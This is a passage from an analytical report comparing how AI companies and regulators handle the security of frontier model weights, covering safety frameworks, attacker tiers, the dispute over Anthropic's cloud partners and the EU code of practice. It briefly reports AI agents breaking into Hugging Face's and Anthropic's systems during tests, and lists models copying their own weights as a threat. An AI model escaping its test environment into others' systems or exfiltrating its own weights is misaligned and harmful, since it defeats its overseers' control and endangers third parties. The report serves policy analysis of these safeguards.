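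OpenAI's 2026 Frontier Governance Framework, written to meet new legal requirements, is more specific about weights. OpenAI encrypts unreleased weights in storage and in transit, requires several people to approve access, and keeps detailed logs. It limits how quickly authorised staff can query the model's parameters through internal tools. It screens and trains employees and contractors, and monitors for unusual activity. It runs models in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that restricts outgoing connections by default.

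This is a good list of controls, but OpenAI doesn't vary it by threshold or say which attackers it should stop. The same framework sorts models into three tiers of ability for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but OpenAI doesn't say whether a model in the top tier gets better protection from theft than one in the bottom tier.

OpenAI first had to apply the Critical threshold in August 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the threshold for cyberattacks. It would therefore strengthen the encryption and protection of the weights, restrict network access, and add monitoring. As intended, a test result raised the required level of security, and OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

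At about the same time, in July, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI now needed its security to protect other people from its models, as well as to keep the models from being stolen. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training while the company isolated its research systems more thoroughly. It designed the new controls so that a single breach would not be enough to reach the internet or other internal networks. It also reduced permanent access rights and began using its own models to test the barriers continuously.

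Some of these controls also protect weights from human thieves. Reducing permanent access rights makes fewer stolen passwords useful, and reducing a network's exits makes a large file harder to remove. Others would help much less. OpenAI's new monitoring examines what models do and, where available, their reasoning, and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. It would not detect an engineer who copies a file without using a model. The two threats could also combine, because a model with access to its own weights might copy them. Google DeepMind lists this among the dangers its security levels should guard against.

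On 1 September OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical rating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) calls Astra the first model the company has placed at that level, and says the company delayed parts of the model's development and release while strengthening safeguards. OpenAI restarted a large training run on 28 August, after putting new security requirements in place.

OpenAI has not yet turned all of these changes into fixed rules. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Six weeks later, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices. The company thought developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns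 from rewards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, organises the safeguards by stage: the company contains models during research, watches them closely during internal use, and protects against misuse and misbehaviour after release.

### Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

Meta used a narrower test in its 2025 framework, which it replaced in 2026. A model crossed a threshold only to the extent that it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, according to the passages METR quotes. A model that helped someone make a biological weapon might therefore not count if a rival's model provided the same help. But if a model reached the highest threshold, critical risk, and Meta couldn't reduce that risk, Meta would stop developing it. This mattered particularly because Meta published many of its models' weights.

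Microsoft rates each dangerous ability as low, medium, high or critical risk. For weapons, a model is high risk if it gives someone with a science or engineering education meaningful help with a known threat, and critical if it significantly lowers the barriers for someone with little skill. Microsoft uses these ratings to help decide which safeguards to apply.

Amazon sets thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Once tests show that a model has crossed one, the development team must apply "appropriate safeguards". Amazon lists its security practices in an appendix, much as it listed its general controls for the UK government in 2023.

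### Which thieves the companies plan for

The frameworks differ most clearly in the attackers they cover.

| Framework and standard | Attackers the company plans to stop | Attackers it leaves out or does not specify |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ASL-3 as revised in May 2025 | Attackers outside government, and less sophisticated insiders | Sophisticated insiders, and insiders working for a state |
| Anthropic, 2026 recommendation to the industry for the most dangerous models | The strongest plausible attackers, at roughly SL4 | Organisations bound by a credible safety regime |
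| Google DeepMind, level 2+ | Insiders, and well-resourced groups outside government | States |
| Google DeepMind, level 4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions, following RAND | The top-priority operations of the most capable states |
| OpenAI, 2026 governance framework | Insiders | No type of outside attacker specified |

Under an unusual exception in Anthropic's recommendation, organisations that follow an enforced safety regime would not need to treat one another as threats to their model weights. The idea is that a rival required to protect a dangerous model properly would do less harm with a stolen copy than a criminal group would. But a company could follow every safety rule and still have a commercial reason to steal a competitor's weights.

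Google DeepMind assumes that the thief and the weapon maker are the same person when it explains why level 2+ is enough for a model that helps with weapons. The people who would benefit most from such a model have modest resources, so they are unlikely to be able to steal it from Google. But a more capable group could steal the weights for money, political advantage or attention, and then sell or publish them. If the weights were available for download, the weapon maker could get them without hacking anyone.

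Companies have a reasonable case for not promising protection against the most capable states. RAND doubted in 2024 that any developer could stop those states' top-priority operations without government help, so a company that made this promise probably could not keep it. Several of these states could also develop weapons without a stolen model. The case is stronger for chemical and biological weapons than for models that automate AI research, which could be extremely valuable even to a powerful state. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both recommend their strongest security for those models.

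### One dangerous model under four frameworks

Suppose a company has trained a model but not released it. In tests, the model gives someone with an undergraduate science degree enough help to make and use a known biological weapon that could kill a very large number of people.

| Company | Threshold the model reaches | Security it calls for | When it applies | If the security is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
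| Anthropic | Known chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 protections or better | Already in place since May 2025, and maintained continuously | Reports the change and its effect on risk, and may consider a pause |
| Google DeepMind | First level for weapons | Level 2+ | Once the model reaches the threshold, for further development or deployment | Must judge the security adequate on other grounds, or the risk is unacceptable |
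| OpenAI | High | "Appropriate security controls" | During development | Does not deploy until it has sufficiently reduced the risks |
| Amazon | Critical threshold for weapons | "Appropriate safeguards" | Once tests show that the model has crossed the threshold | Conditions for stopping deployment, but none for stopping development |

All four companies would treat this model as dangerous, but only Google DeepMind specifies a security level for it. Anthropic's requirement is fairly clear because ASL-3 already exists and the company has described some of its controls. OpenAI lists controls for unreleased weights elsewhere, but readers have to assume these are the "appropriate" ones for this model. Amazon's requirement is the least clear.

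Google DeepMind and OpenAI both apply security before release, so their requirements cover this model even though the company has not released it.

If the next version could help a team of experts design an entirely new biological weapon, OpenAI would move it from High to Critical, which requires safeguards throughout development. Anthropic would recommend roughly SL4 to the industry, but for itself it would plan ASL-3 protections over a wider range of uses. Google DeepMind has only one full threshold for such weapons, so its recommendation would stay at level 2+, although it says it may protect a model better than its framework requires. Only OpenAI's framework would impose a stricter duty on the company itself because of the increased danger, and it doesn't define what that duty means for the weights.

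### Who has published a framework

The first three frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, came before the Seoul commitments. Naver and the coding start-up Magic published theirs later in 2024, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon followed in the days before the Paris summit or as it opened. By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks. The other four were Cohere, G42, Nvidia and xAI.

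Ten months after the deadline in the original text had passed, METR's list included twelve of the twenty companies that had signed by then. Ten of the original sixteen signatories had published, and six had not: IBM, Inflection, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. Of the four that joined in February 2025, Magic and Nvidia had published, while MiniMax and 01.ai had not.

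METR also recorded which elements each framework included. The table groups the companies by the three elements that matter most for weights.

| Companies | Capability thresholds | Weight security | Conditions for halting development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon, xAI | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | No | Yes | Yes |
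| Cohere | No | Yes | No |
| Naver | No | No | No |

Seven companies therefore had the complete mechanism, at least in outline. METR recorded only whether an element was present, so a single sentence about security could count as much as a detailed standard. The comparison came before Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, after which Anthropic's conditions for halting development depend largely on what its competitors are doing.

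The smaller companies used the freedom of the Seoul text in different ways. Magic's thresholds were "illustrative", and it promised to develop detailed tests before deploying frontier coding models. G42 covered biological weapons and cyberattacks, and its biological threshold included help for someone with only introductory biology experience. Both companies' frameworks were similar in design to those of the larger laboratories. Cohere, which builds models for businesses, concentrated on harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination. Its framework included weight security but had no capability thresholds at which a more dangerous model would need stronger protection.

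Naver was the only company on METR's list whose framework had no provision on weight security. The framework covered loss of control and misuse, including the use of a model to make biochemical weapons, and it set conditions for not deploying a model. It left out security controls for unreleased weights, which the Seoul text gives as an example of what a framework might explain.

None of the three Chinese signatories was on METR's list. All three have published weights of their own models, which may make weight security seem less urgent to them. But a company that regularly publishes its weights still needs a framework to decide in advance which models would be too dangerous to publish.

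### What changed since the 2023 answers

Six of the seven companies that answered the UK government in 2023 later published frameworks, so readers can compare what they put in writing.

| Company | Answer in 2023 | Later framework |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | A long list of company-wide controls | Thresholds and an appendix of security practices |
| Anthropic | A link to recommendations it was still putting into practice | ASL-3 protections, and a recommendation of roughly SL4 for the industry |
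| Google DeepMind | Google's general security, and an early idea for risk categories | A recommended security level for each of five abilities |
| Inflection | "A high level of security" | Not among the twelve |
| Meta | Access to unreleased weights based on job requirements | In 2025, a promise to stop developing a model if it could not reduce a critical risk |
| Microsoft | Stricter controls for undefined "highly capable" models | Four defined levels of risk |
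| OpenAI | Weights shared only with Microsoft, and outside audits | Encryption, approval by several people, logging and staff screening |

OpenAI added the most detail about its controls. Its 2026 framework covers insiders, encryption of weights and approval by more than one person, none of which its 2023 security answer mentioned. But the framework omits OpenAI's earlier statement that it shared weights only with Microsoft, and does not identify which outside companies hold copies.

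Google DeepMind became more precise about how much security a model needs. The 2026 framework defines thresholds and levels, but it relies mainly on testing models that already exist. The company's 2023 idea of assigning risk categories before training would have handled the timing problem better, although it depended on predicting a model's abilities correctly.

Anthropic's record is more mixed. In its 2023 answer, it described no controls of its own, so the measures it reported in May 2025 were a clear improvement. But it has become less specific about what it will require in future. In 2024 it replaced detailed security measures with broader outcomes, and in 2026 it stopped defining lists of controls for future models, which it had found "overly rigid". Its summary of current protections mentions "a number of noteworthy security controls" without listing them and leaves the details to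 other documents.

In 2023, Microsoft promised stricter controls for highly capable models without saying what "highly capable" meant. Its framework now explains what would make a model highly capable in each area of risk. Meta had restricted access to particular models, and it has now named a point at which it would stop developing one. These changes stem more from the Seoul commitments' promises on thresholds than from the sentence on investing in cybersecurity.

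Some gaps from 2023 remain. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not explain in their frameworks what they would do if someone else already had a copy of the weights. The UK government had asked developers to prepare for security incidents, and OpenAI does now have a plan to investigate them, find their causes, and report them where the law requires. Anthropic promises to tell readers about noteworthy changes in its protections. Google DeepMind aims to share information with governments if a model that has crossed a threshold poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety.

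## Have the companies kept their promises on weight security?

A company could publish the security policy it promised without introducing the controls the policy describes, or introduce them all and still lose its weights to the kind of thief it said it could stop. Anyone can check whether a company has published a policy. It is harder to check whether the controls exist, because most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. It is hardest to check whether the controls work, because a full public account of a company's defences would help attackers.

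### Who published a framework

Twelve of the twenty Seoul signatories had published a safety framework by December 2025. According to METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, one of the other eight, Samsung, had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Another, IBM, had summarised its existing governance practices, which METR did not count as a framework for severe risks. The remaining six had published nothing that METR counted.

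The Midas Project, a watchdog non-profit, rated each signatory in an online tracker after the February 2025 deadline. It concluded that companies had fallen short, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*. It credited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with addressing serious dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks.

At least two of the six companies still had no framework in the summer of 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to 3 June, urged both Mistral and Z.ai, the new name of Zhipu.ai, to publish one. Mistral, which came last of the nine companies in the index, replied in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the index penalised open models, and that users of those models can build in whatever safety controls they need.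 That may be a fair complaint about some of the grades, but it doesn't explain why Mistral had no framework. Mistral had promised in Seoul to protect its unreleased weights, and one of the two leaks that RAND counted in 2024 was of a Mistral model.

Publishing a framework is also weak evidence of weight security, since Naver published one that had no provision on weights.

### What companies have shown in public

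*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* gives weight security its own score. The researchers turned the eight White House promises into 30 yes-or-no tests and applied them to sixteen companies, ten of which also signed the Seoul commitments. A company passed a test only if material it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised. Two researchers scored every test separately and agreed about three-quarters of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

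For the three tests on weights, the researchers looked for cybersecurity practices that protected the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff could access the weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each passed two of the three, and Amazon and Google each passed one. Nearly all the other companies passed none. Overall, companies did worse on this promise than on any of the other seven.

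The study gives two averages for weight security, 17 per cent in its summary and 23 per cent in its results. The text lists Palantir, an American data company, as scoring zero, but the table gives it full marks, which accounts for the whole difference. Palantir didn't sign the Seoul commitments, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the ten companies that did. Five of those ten passed at least one test, while Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Meta and Nvidia passed none.

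A score of zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, which is different from finding weak security. The companies had promised to protect their weights, not to publish how. The researchers accepted that secrecy could be reasonable but pointed out that each test had been passed by at least one company, so the others could probably reveal a little more without helping thieves.

A company that scored zero on the insider test may still have had an insider programme. Amazon and Google both failed, though both had told the UK government in 2023 about their work against insider threats. The researchers failed Amazon because they found no evidence specific to Nova, its main model. This standard is defensible, because a company-wide security team may not watch the systems where the company's own researchers keep weights.

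The scores can also overstate what a company has done. Anthropic passed the cybersecurity test because it "is implementing" two-party controls and other good practices, so it received credit for unfinished work.

The scoring rules made weight security look worse compared with some other promises. Companies that made no audio or images automatically received full marks for watermarking, but those that developed few models, and so had few weights to protect, received no similar allowance on weight security. The researchers thought the White House had been wrong to ask the same things of companies with such different businesses.

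### What the frameworks say about security

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed only the written policies that companies had promised in Seoul. They worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses how AI companies manage risk, and scored all twelve frameworks from 0 to 100 per cent on each of 65 weighted criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent.

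The companies differed far more on security measures. Amazon scored highest, at 74 per cent, with nearly three pages of detail that included named encryption standards. Naver and xAI scored zero. Naver described no measures, and xAI wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards". METR's simpler comparison had counted xAI as covering weight security.

The table compares five companies' scores for weights in the White House study with the scores that Stelling and colleagues gave their security measures.

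| Company | Public evidence of protecting weights, end of 2024 | Security measures written into the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 33% | 74% |
| Anthropic | 67% | 40% |
| Meta | 0% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 67% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 40% |

Among these five, Amazon moves from fourth place to first because the White House study was scored on evidence about weights in particular, while Stelling and colleagues gave high marks for precise descriptions of security. Amazon has described its security precisely since its 2023 answer to the UK government. Meta did badly by both standards. Neither column measures how hard it would be to steal a company's weights.

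Stelling and colleagues also scored how clearly each company stated how much security a dangerous model would need. G42 scored highest, at 90 per cent, though SaferAI had helped to write its framework. Google DeepMind and Meta scored 75 per cent. OpenAI scored 10 per cent because it listed many controls but did not say how much protection would be enough. Readers can compare that list with what OpenAI later does, but can't tell whether the controls would meet a particular security goal.

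The companies scored lowest on evidence that their measures work. Amazon scored 50 per cent for using formal methods, which prove mathematically that software behaves as specified, on some of its controls. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored 25 per cent for testing their defences, and the other eight scored 10 per cent or less. Only Anthropic and OpenAI earned any credit for having outsiders verify that their security met the required level. Anthropic mentioned independent audits that it planned but had not made mandatory, and OpenAI mentioned independent audits for models that reach its "High" threshold.

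All these scores describe documents, and Stelling and colleagues warned that a company's practice could be better or worse than its framework. They gave xAI as an example of worse practice, because it promised in its framework to share the results of its safety tests, then released its Grok 4 model without the document that would normally contain them. The scores also predate Anthropic's rewrite of its policy in February 2026.

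For the Future of Life Institute's broader index, published in July 2026, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas. They used 37 indicators, drawing on public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. One indicator covers the Seoul commitments as a whole, but none covers weight security specifically, so a company's overall grade is very weak evidence of how it guards its weights.

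The index's reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier promises to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger threshold. Those promises gave security requirements much of their force, because a company that couldn't protect a dangerous model was supposed to stop work on it. Axios pointed out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. That is a reason to be cautious about the grades, which depend on judgement, but it matters less for the finding about pauses, which anyone can check by comparing the old and new policies.

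### The companies' own accounts

OpenAI reported on its Bletchley and Seoul promises just before the Paris summit in February 2025. On weights, it wrote that it had made "significant investments in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" to protect its research systems. It mentioned strict access controls, internal and external penetration tests, and a bug bounty. It had also published an outline of the security design of its research supercomputers and was exploring new kinds of protection.

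OpenAI had promised in Seoul to invest in these safeguards, so if the statement is true, it kept its promise. OpenAI gave no sums, staff numbers or dates, and did not name an attacker that the investments should stop. The statement closely follows the wording of the pledge. The White House study, which used evidence from up to about five weeks before the statement, had given OpenAI no credit for an insider threat programme. The statement would not obviously have changed that result, because OpenAI said it had invested in safeguards against insiders without saying what they were.

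*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* examines similar statements from eight companies and sometimes disagrees with their conclusions. For example, Meta counted publishing material about its models as sharing information with others, but the paper gives credit only for sharing something that wasn't already public. It criticises companies that relied on their own judgement to declare a promise fulfilled and offered no proof. It prefers Anthropic's approach, a web page that lists each of the company's commitments beside the actions it has taken, but notes that such a page doesn't show that the actions are sufficient.

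Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has also required it to publish roadmaps with goals for security and three other areas, and to grade its progress publicly. Anthropic calls these "public goals" and says they are not hard commitments. Because it chooses the goals and grades itself, it has an incentive to choose easy ones. But dated goals and published grades would give outsiders more to check than OpenAI's report of significant investments.

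### The dispute over Anthropic's cloud partners

The most detailed public argument about whether a company kept a security promise concerns ASL-3, the standard Anthropic activated in May 2025. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Habryka (2025) argued that Anthropic could not stop some attackers it had promised to stop. Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, had sent the argument to Anthropic a month or two before publishing it.

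Anthropic's policy said ASL-3 would leave the company "highly protected" against most attempts to steal weights, including attempts by corporate espionage teams. It excluded attacks by states that specifically targeted the company, and by about ten other groups with resources similar to a state's. It also excluded "sophisticated insiders", defined as insiders who have access to systems that process the weights, or who can request it. The standard therefore does not cover a recruited engineer who can already read the weights.

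Anthropic offers its Claude models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so copies of the weights must be in those companies' data centres. Habryka inferred from the number of regions where Claude was available that there were many such data centres, and that most had no exceptional security. If a senior executive at one of these companies ordered it, an espionage team could walk up to the machines, alter the access records, or redirect traffic so that Claude ran on a machine the team controlled.

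Encryption offers limited protection against someone with unlimited physical access, who may be able to copy the decrypted weights from a machine's memory. Anthropic had published a paper on how to make this much harder, but Habryka believed that most data centres had not adopted its recommendations. On this reasoning, the espionage teams of at least three companies could steal the weights, although Anthropic's policy listed such teams among the attackers it would stop.

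Habryka didn't think such a theft was likely. The post's discussion gives a rough estimate of 50 per cent that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of it, and about 6 per cent that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. Habryka did not consider Anthropic's use of outside data centres especially reckless either. Habryka's complaint was that a company should follow its written policy as worded.

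Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in every environment where it ran its models, including its partners' clouds, and had made no exceptions. Clinton could not discuss particular partners. Holden Karnofsky, another Anthropic employee, instead said the threat was outside the policy's scope because the change of 14 May 2025 excluded sophisticated insiders. On this reading, an insider could be someone at a partner company who had authorised access. Karnofsky also doubted that the cloud companies had teams whose job was to steal from their partners.

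Habryka and Karnofsky then disagreed about who counted as an "insider". People Habryka had asked about the policy took the word to mean Anthropic's own staff. He expected the exclusion to cover 50 to 100 people on that reading, but 2,000 to 3,000 if it included everyone with access to the machines. Karnofsky thought the second figure was much too high, because few people at the partners were authorised to access the weights. He pointed to a US government definition of insider threats that seemed to support a broad meaning.

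Under Karnofsky's clarification, only people with authorised access to the weights count as sophisticated insiders, so the exclusion is fairly small. But Anthropic then has to be able to stop a data centre manager who can reach the machines but isn't authorised to access the weights. Karnofsky's impression was that it could, though he did not know all the details of how the company had checked its partners' security and said the judgement was not his to make.

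Habryka showed that the policy was unclear, but did not show that Anthropic had broken it. The case for a violation depends on how the partners' data centres work, which Habryka had to infer from the outside. Anthropic's defence depends on the same facts, but the company gave only an assurance. The May change came shortly before the standard took effect, which raises the suspicion that Anthropic could not have met the earlier version. Anthropic may also have sincerely decided that the excluded attackers mattered less.

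The argument was possible only because Anthropic had named the attackers it would stop, which a company promising "appropriate" security does not do. Karnofsky concluded from it that putting so much detail in the policy was probably a mistake, because companies can't know in advance which protections will matter most. Anthropic made the policy less specific when it rewrote it a few months later. But, as Williams and Freund note, the company still commits to at least ASL-3 protections for models that reach its weapons thresholds, so what ASL-3 requires of cloud partners still matters.

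### What the incidents of 2026 show

In October 2026, researchers at the security start-up Cathedral said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in under twelve hours. The agents reached salary records and internal messages, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems*. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details but no model weights. It said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the company's bug bounty rules.

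The intrusion is evidence about Anthropic's office systems and its suppliers. It is consistent with a design that stops someone who breaks into the business systems from reaching the weights, which is one of the main aims of weight security. But the intrusion did not test the systems that hold the weights, so it can't show that they would have resisted a determined attempt. It also shows a weakness in the company's supply chain. The UK catalogue included supply-chain checks among its practices for developers, but the Seoul pledge did not mention them.

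The arrest that month of the OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recorder in a conference room is even weaker evidence about weight security, since OpenAI said it had no sign that the engineer had taken any weights. The company found the device, which counts in its favour, but someone had managed to install it in a room used by executives. If the accusation is true, OpenAI's screening and monitoring of staff did not prevent a serious breach by an insider, although recording a meeting is far easier than copying several terabytes without triggering an alarm.

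The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July is more troubling for weight security. OpenAI's later redesign was meant to ensure that a single breach could not reach the internet, which suggests that one might have been enough before. A gap that lets agents out could also help a thief steal weights, although copying such large files through it would be much harder than sending commands.

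None of these three incidents involved a reported theft of weights. The Meta and Mistral leaks that RAND counted both happened before the companies signed the Seoul commitments, so neither breached them. A future theft would not strictly prove that a signatory had broken its promise to invest in cybersecurity, but it would be better evidence against a company such as Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which has said what kind of attacker its security should stop.

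### Who could check from the inside

Governments have had access to some companies' models for several years, but testing a model doesn't show how easily someone could steal it. OpenAI says the US and UK AI safety institutes tested the capabilities of two of its models, o1-preview and o1. According to the White House study, the American institute's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic also let it examine models for risks. Testers can do much of this work through an online interface. To inspect weight security, they would have to see who can read the files, examine the logs, visit the data centres and try to get a copy out.

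The signatories agreed in Seoul to share unpublished details with trusted actors such as their home governments, so a company might have satisfied officials about its security without any public record. This is another reason not to treat a low disclosure score as proof of a broken promise, but it also means the public has to trust private discussions it can't check.

Auditors paid by the companies could also check weight security, and their role is about to grow. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported on 4 December that a White House task force on advanced AI had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. An audit that covered only a model's behaviour would not show whether its weights were protected from theft. Nor would the testing proposed in the draft SAFE AI Act in Congress, which would place government evaluators inside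 AI companies to test models before anyone used them. However, the government could build on that arrangement if it wanted the evaluators to examine security as well.

A commenter on Habryka's post suggested that weak security might have one advantage while no such inspections exist: a government worried about a secret model in another country could steal the weights and examine them. The commenter called this a terrible solution to auditing, and weak security would give criminals the same opportunity. An inspector could do the job without theft. In the dispute over Anthropic's cloud partners, for example, a specialist with permission from both companies could try to copy the weights from a working machine in a partner's data centre, then report whether the attempt succeeded without publishing how.

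## Did weight security become a standard or a legal duty?

Weight security became both a standard and a legal duty, in different places. The UK government wrote one sentence on model weights that is now part of a voluntary European standard. The European Union and California put duties into law, and the EU's code of practice gives the most detail on what protecting weights involves.

### From British guidelines to a European standard

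In November 2023, a month after the UK government published its catalogue, the National Cyber Security Centre and its American counterpart issued voluntary guidelines for secure AI system development. Agencies from 18 countries endorsed them, according to the UK government's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*. The NCSC aimed them mainly at providers of AI systems, a much larger group than the few companies that train frontier models. The guidelines warn of attackers who acquire a model's weights directly and of those who reconstruct a model by querying it, according to a summary by the assurance company LRQA.

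The UK government then turned the guidelines into the *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), which has 13 principles and covers any business or individual that creates or adapts an AI model, except academics who build systems only for research. Under the code, developers "shall put proportionate protections in place" where weights could be confidential. "Shall" marks a requirement, but the code is voluntary, so the requirement applies only to companies that claim to follow it.

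The word "proportionate" leaves developers as much discretion as the 2023 catalogue did. Some of the code's other provisions are firmer. Developers must write and test plans for security incidents, and keep development work in separate environments where people have only the access they need. The code also recommends that contracts with cloud providers support its requirements, which is relevant to any company that stores its weights in someone else's data centre.

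The UK government added the sentence on weights after consulting on a draft, to recognise that weights and training data might be confidential, according to its *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025). The consultation began on 15 May 2024, six days before the Seoul announcement, and received 123 responses.

Britain took the code to ETSI, a European standards body, which adopted a revised version as the standard EN 304 223 on 8 December 2025. The published text (ETSI, 2025) repeats the British sentence on weights word for word. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse the standard and withdraw any conflicting ones, according to ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026). These deadlines bind the standards bodies and place no duty on AI companies. The standard could still gain some force if customers wrote it into contracts or regulators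 relied on it. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) presents it as supporting the EU AI Act's cyber security provisions, particularly those for "high-risk" systems, a separate category from the most powerful general-purpose models.

The standard adds little for a frontier developer. Its requirements also have to suit systems such as a hospital chatbot and a fraud detection system, both examples in ETSI's guide to applying it, so they can hardly include the defences needed to stop a criminal syndicate from stealing a frontier model. A companion document explains how to assess whether a system conforms, so an outsider could at least check a company's claim to meet the standard.

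ETSI says it built the standard on the NCSC guidelines and the UK code, and the trade association techUK gives the same account in *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. The standard does not obviously draw on the 2023 catalogue or the Seoul commitments. Its reference list omits both, though it includes the G7's Hiroshima code and OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework. The catalogue and the standard share several practices, such as keeping an inventory of assets and being able to restore a known good state. A common source could explain this, since the catalogue also relied on NCSC advice.

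### The British bill

The UK government planned to turn the Seoul pledge into law more directly. In the foreword to its January 2025 consultation response, the Technology Secretary, Peter Kyle, promised binding requirements for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI systems". The legislation would build on the voluntary commitments from Bletchley and Seoul and strengthen the AI Safety Institute. Kyle did not say whether it would cover model weights. Ministers postponed the bill later in 2025, and that year the EU and California moved ahead of the UK on regulation, although the UK had been the first to ask companies how they protected their weights.

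### The EU names the attackers

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it calls models with systemic risk, to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for those models and their physical infrastructure. Because "adequate" is no clearer than "robust" was in the Seoul commitments, independent experts wrote a code showing how a company could comply, and the EU published it on 10 July 2025. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) devotes one of its safety chapter's ten commitments and a long appendix to security.

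A company that follows the code must set a "Security Goal" naming the attackers its defences should stop. These must include insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state, and the company may add others to suit its models. The code defines the outside attackers as an operation comparable to ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to €1 million and substantial hacking infrastructure, but no existing access to the company.

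RAND placed these attackers at SL3 and described the outside group in almost the same terms, with the budget in dollars. The code also names RAND's study as guidance that companies can compare their defences against. The code sets no specific requirement for defending against states, though a company must plan for any other attackers it expects.

The definition of insiders is broad and depends on access to sensitive resources, regardless of employer. It includes senior managers, senior researchers, disgruntled employees and industrial spies who have infiltrated the company, as well as AI models that copy their own weights. This definition would have helped in the argument over whether staff at Anthropic's cloud partners counted as insiders. It also fits poorly with Anthropic's May 2025 decision to exclude sophisticated insiders from its ASL-3 standard, since a senior researcher is likely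 to be a sophisticated insider.

The appendix then lists controls for unreleased "parameters", the code's word for weights:

- The company keeps a register of every device and location that holds a copy, and gets an alert if someone copies the weights to a device it doesn't manage.
- It encrypts the weights in storage and in transit, and decrypts them only for legitimate use, into memory that doesn't keep them.
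- It authorises only the people and software that need access, and reviews the list at least every six months.
- It limits how fast data can leave through any interface to the weights.
- It checks the background of employees and contractors who might gain access, and periodically tests the integrity of its staff.

An engineer bribed to copy the weights would have to get the file through a rate-limited interface and onto an outside device without triggering an alert. A company can replace any listed control with another that achieves the same objective if it justifies the change.

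A company would have to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the exfiltration of weights, to the EU's AI Office. The code requires a first report within five days after the company learns that its model was involved, then updates at least every four weeks until the company has resolved the incident. In Seoul, companies had agreed only to work towards sharing information.

The code also addresses the problem of secrecy by letting officials judge, at least on paper, defences that outsiders can't see. Before putting a model on the market, a company sends the AI Office a report setting out its Security Goal, all its security measures and how they meet the goal. The AI Office receives the report without redactions, apart from any that national security law requires. The public gets at most a summary, from which the company can remove details that would help attackers.

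The code calls for independent security reviews only if a company's own expertise is inadequate, and a company can easily conclude that its expertise is adequate. The whole security commitment also stops applying to any model less capable than one whose weights are already public. This is reasonable, because a thief would gain little from the weaker model, but each powerful open-weight release can remove other companies' models from the code's protection.

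### How far the EU code binds

Companies must obey the Act whether or not they sign the voluntary code. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the member states' AI Board have judged the code an adequate way to show compliance. A company that doesn't sign has to show compliance by other means. But according to the code's opening pages, following it isn't conclusive proof of compliance.

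The Commission lists eight of the twenty Seoul signatories as having signed the whole code: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. A ninth, xAI, signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta and the three Chinese companies aren't on the list. METR had counted no published framework from IBM or Mistral by December 2025, but the code requires a framework from any signatory with a model powerful enough to fall under the safety chapter. A signatory can meet this duty by giving its framework to the AI Office, and must publish a summary only where that helps to assess or reduce risk. The lack of a public framework is therefore weaker evidence of inaction than it was before the code.

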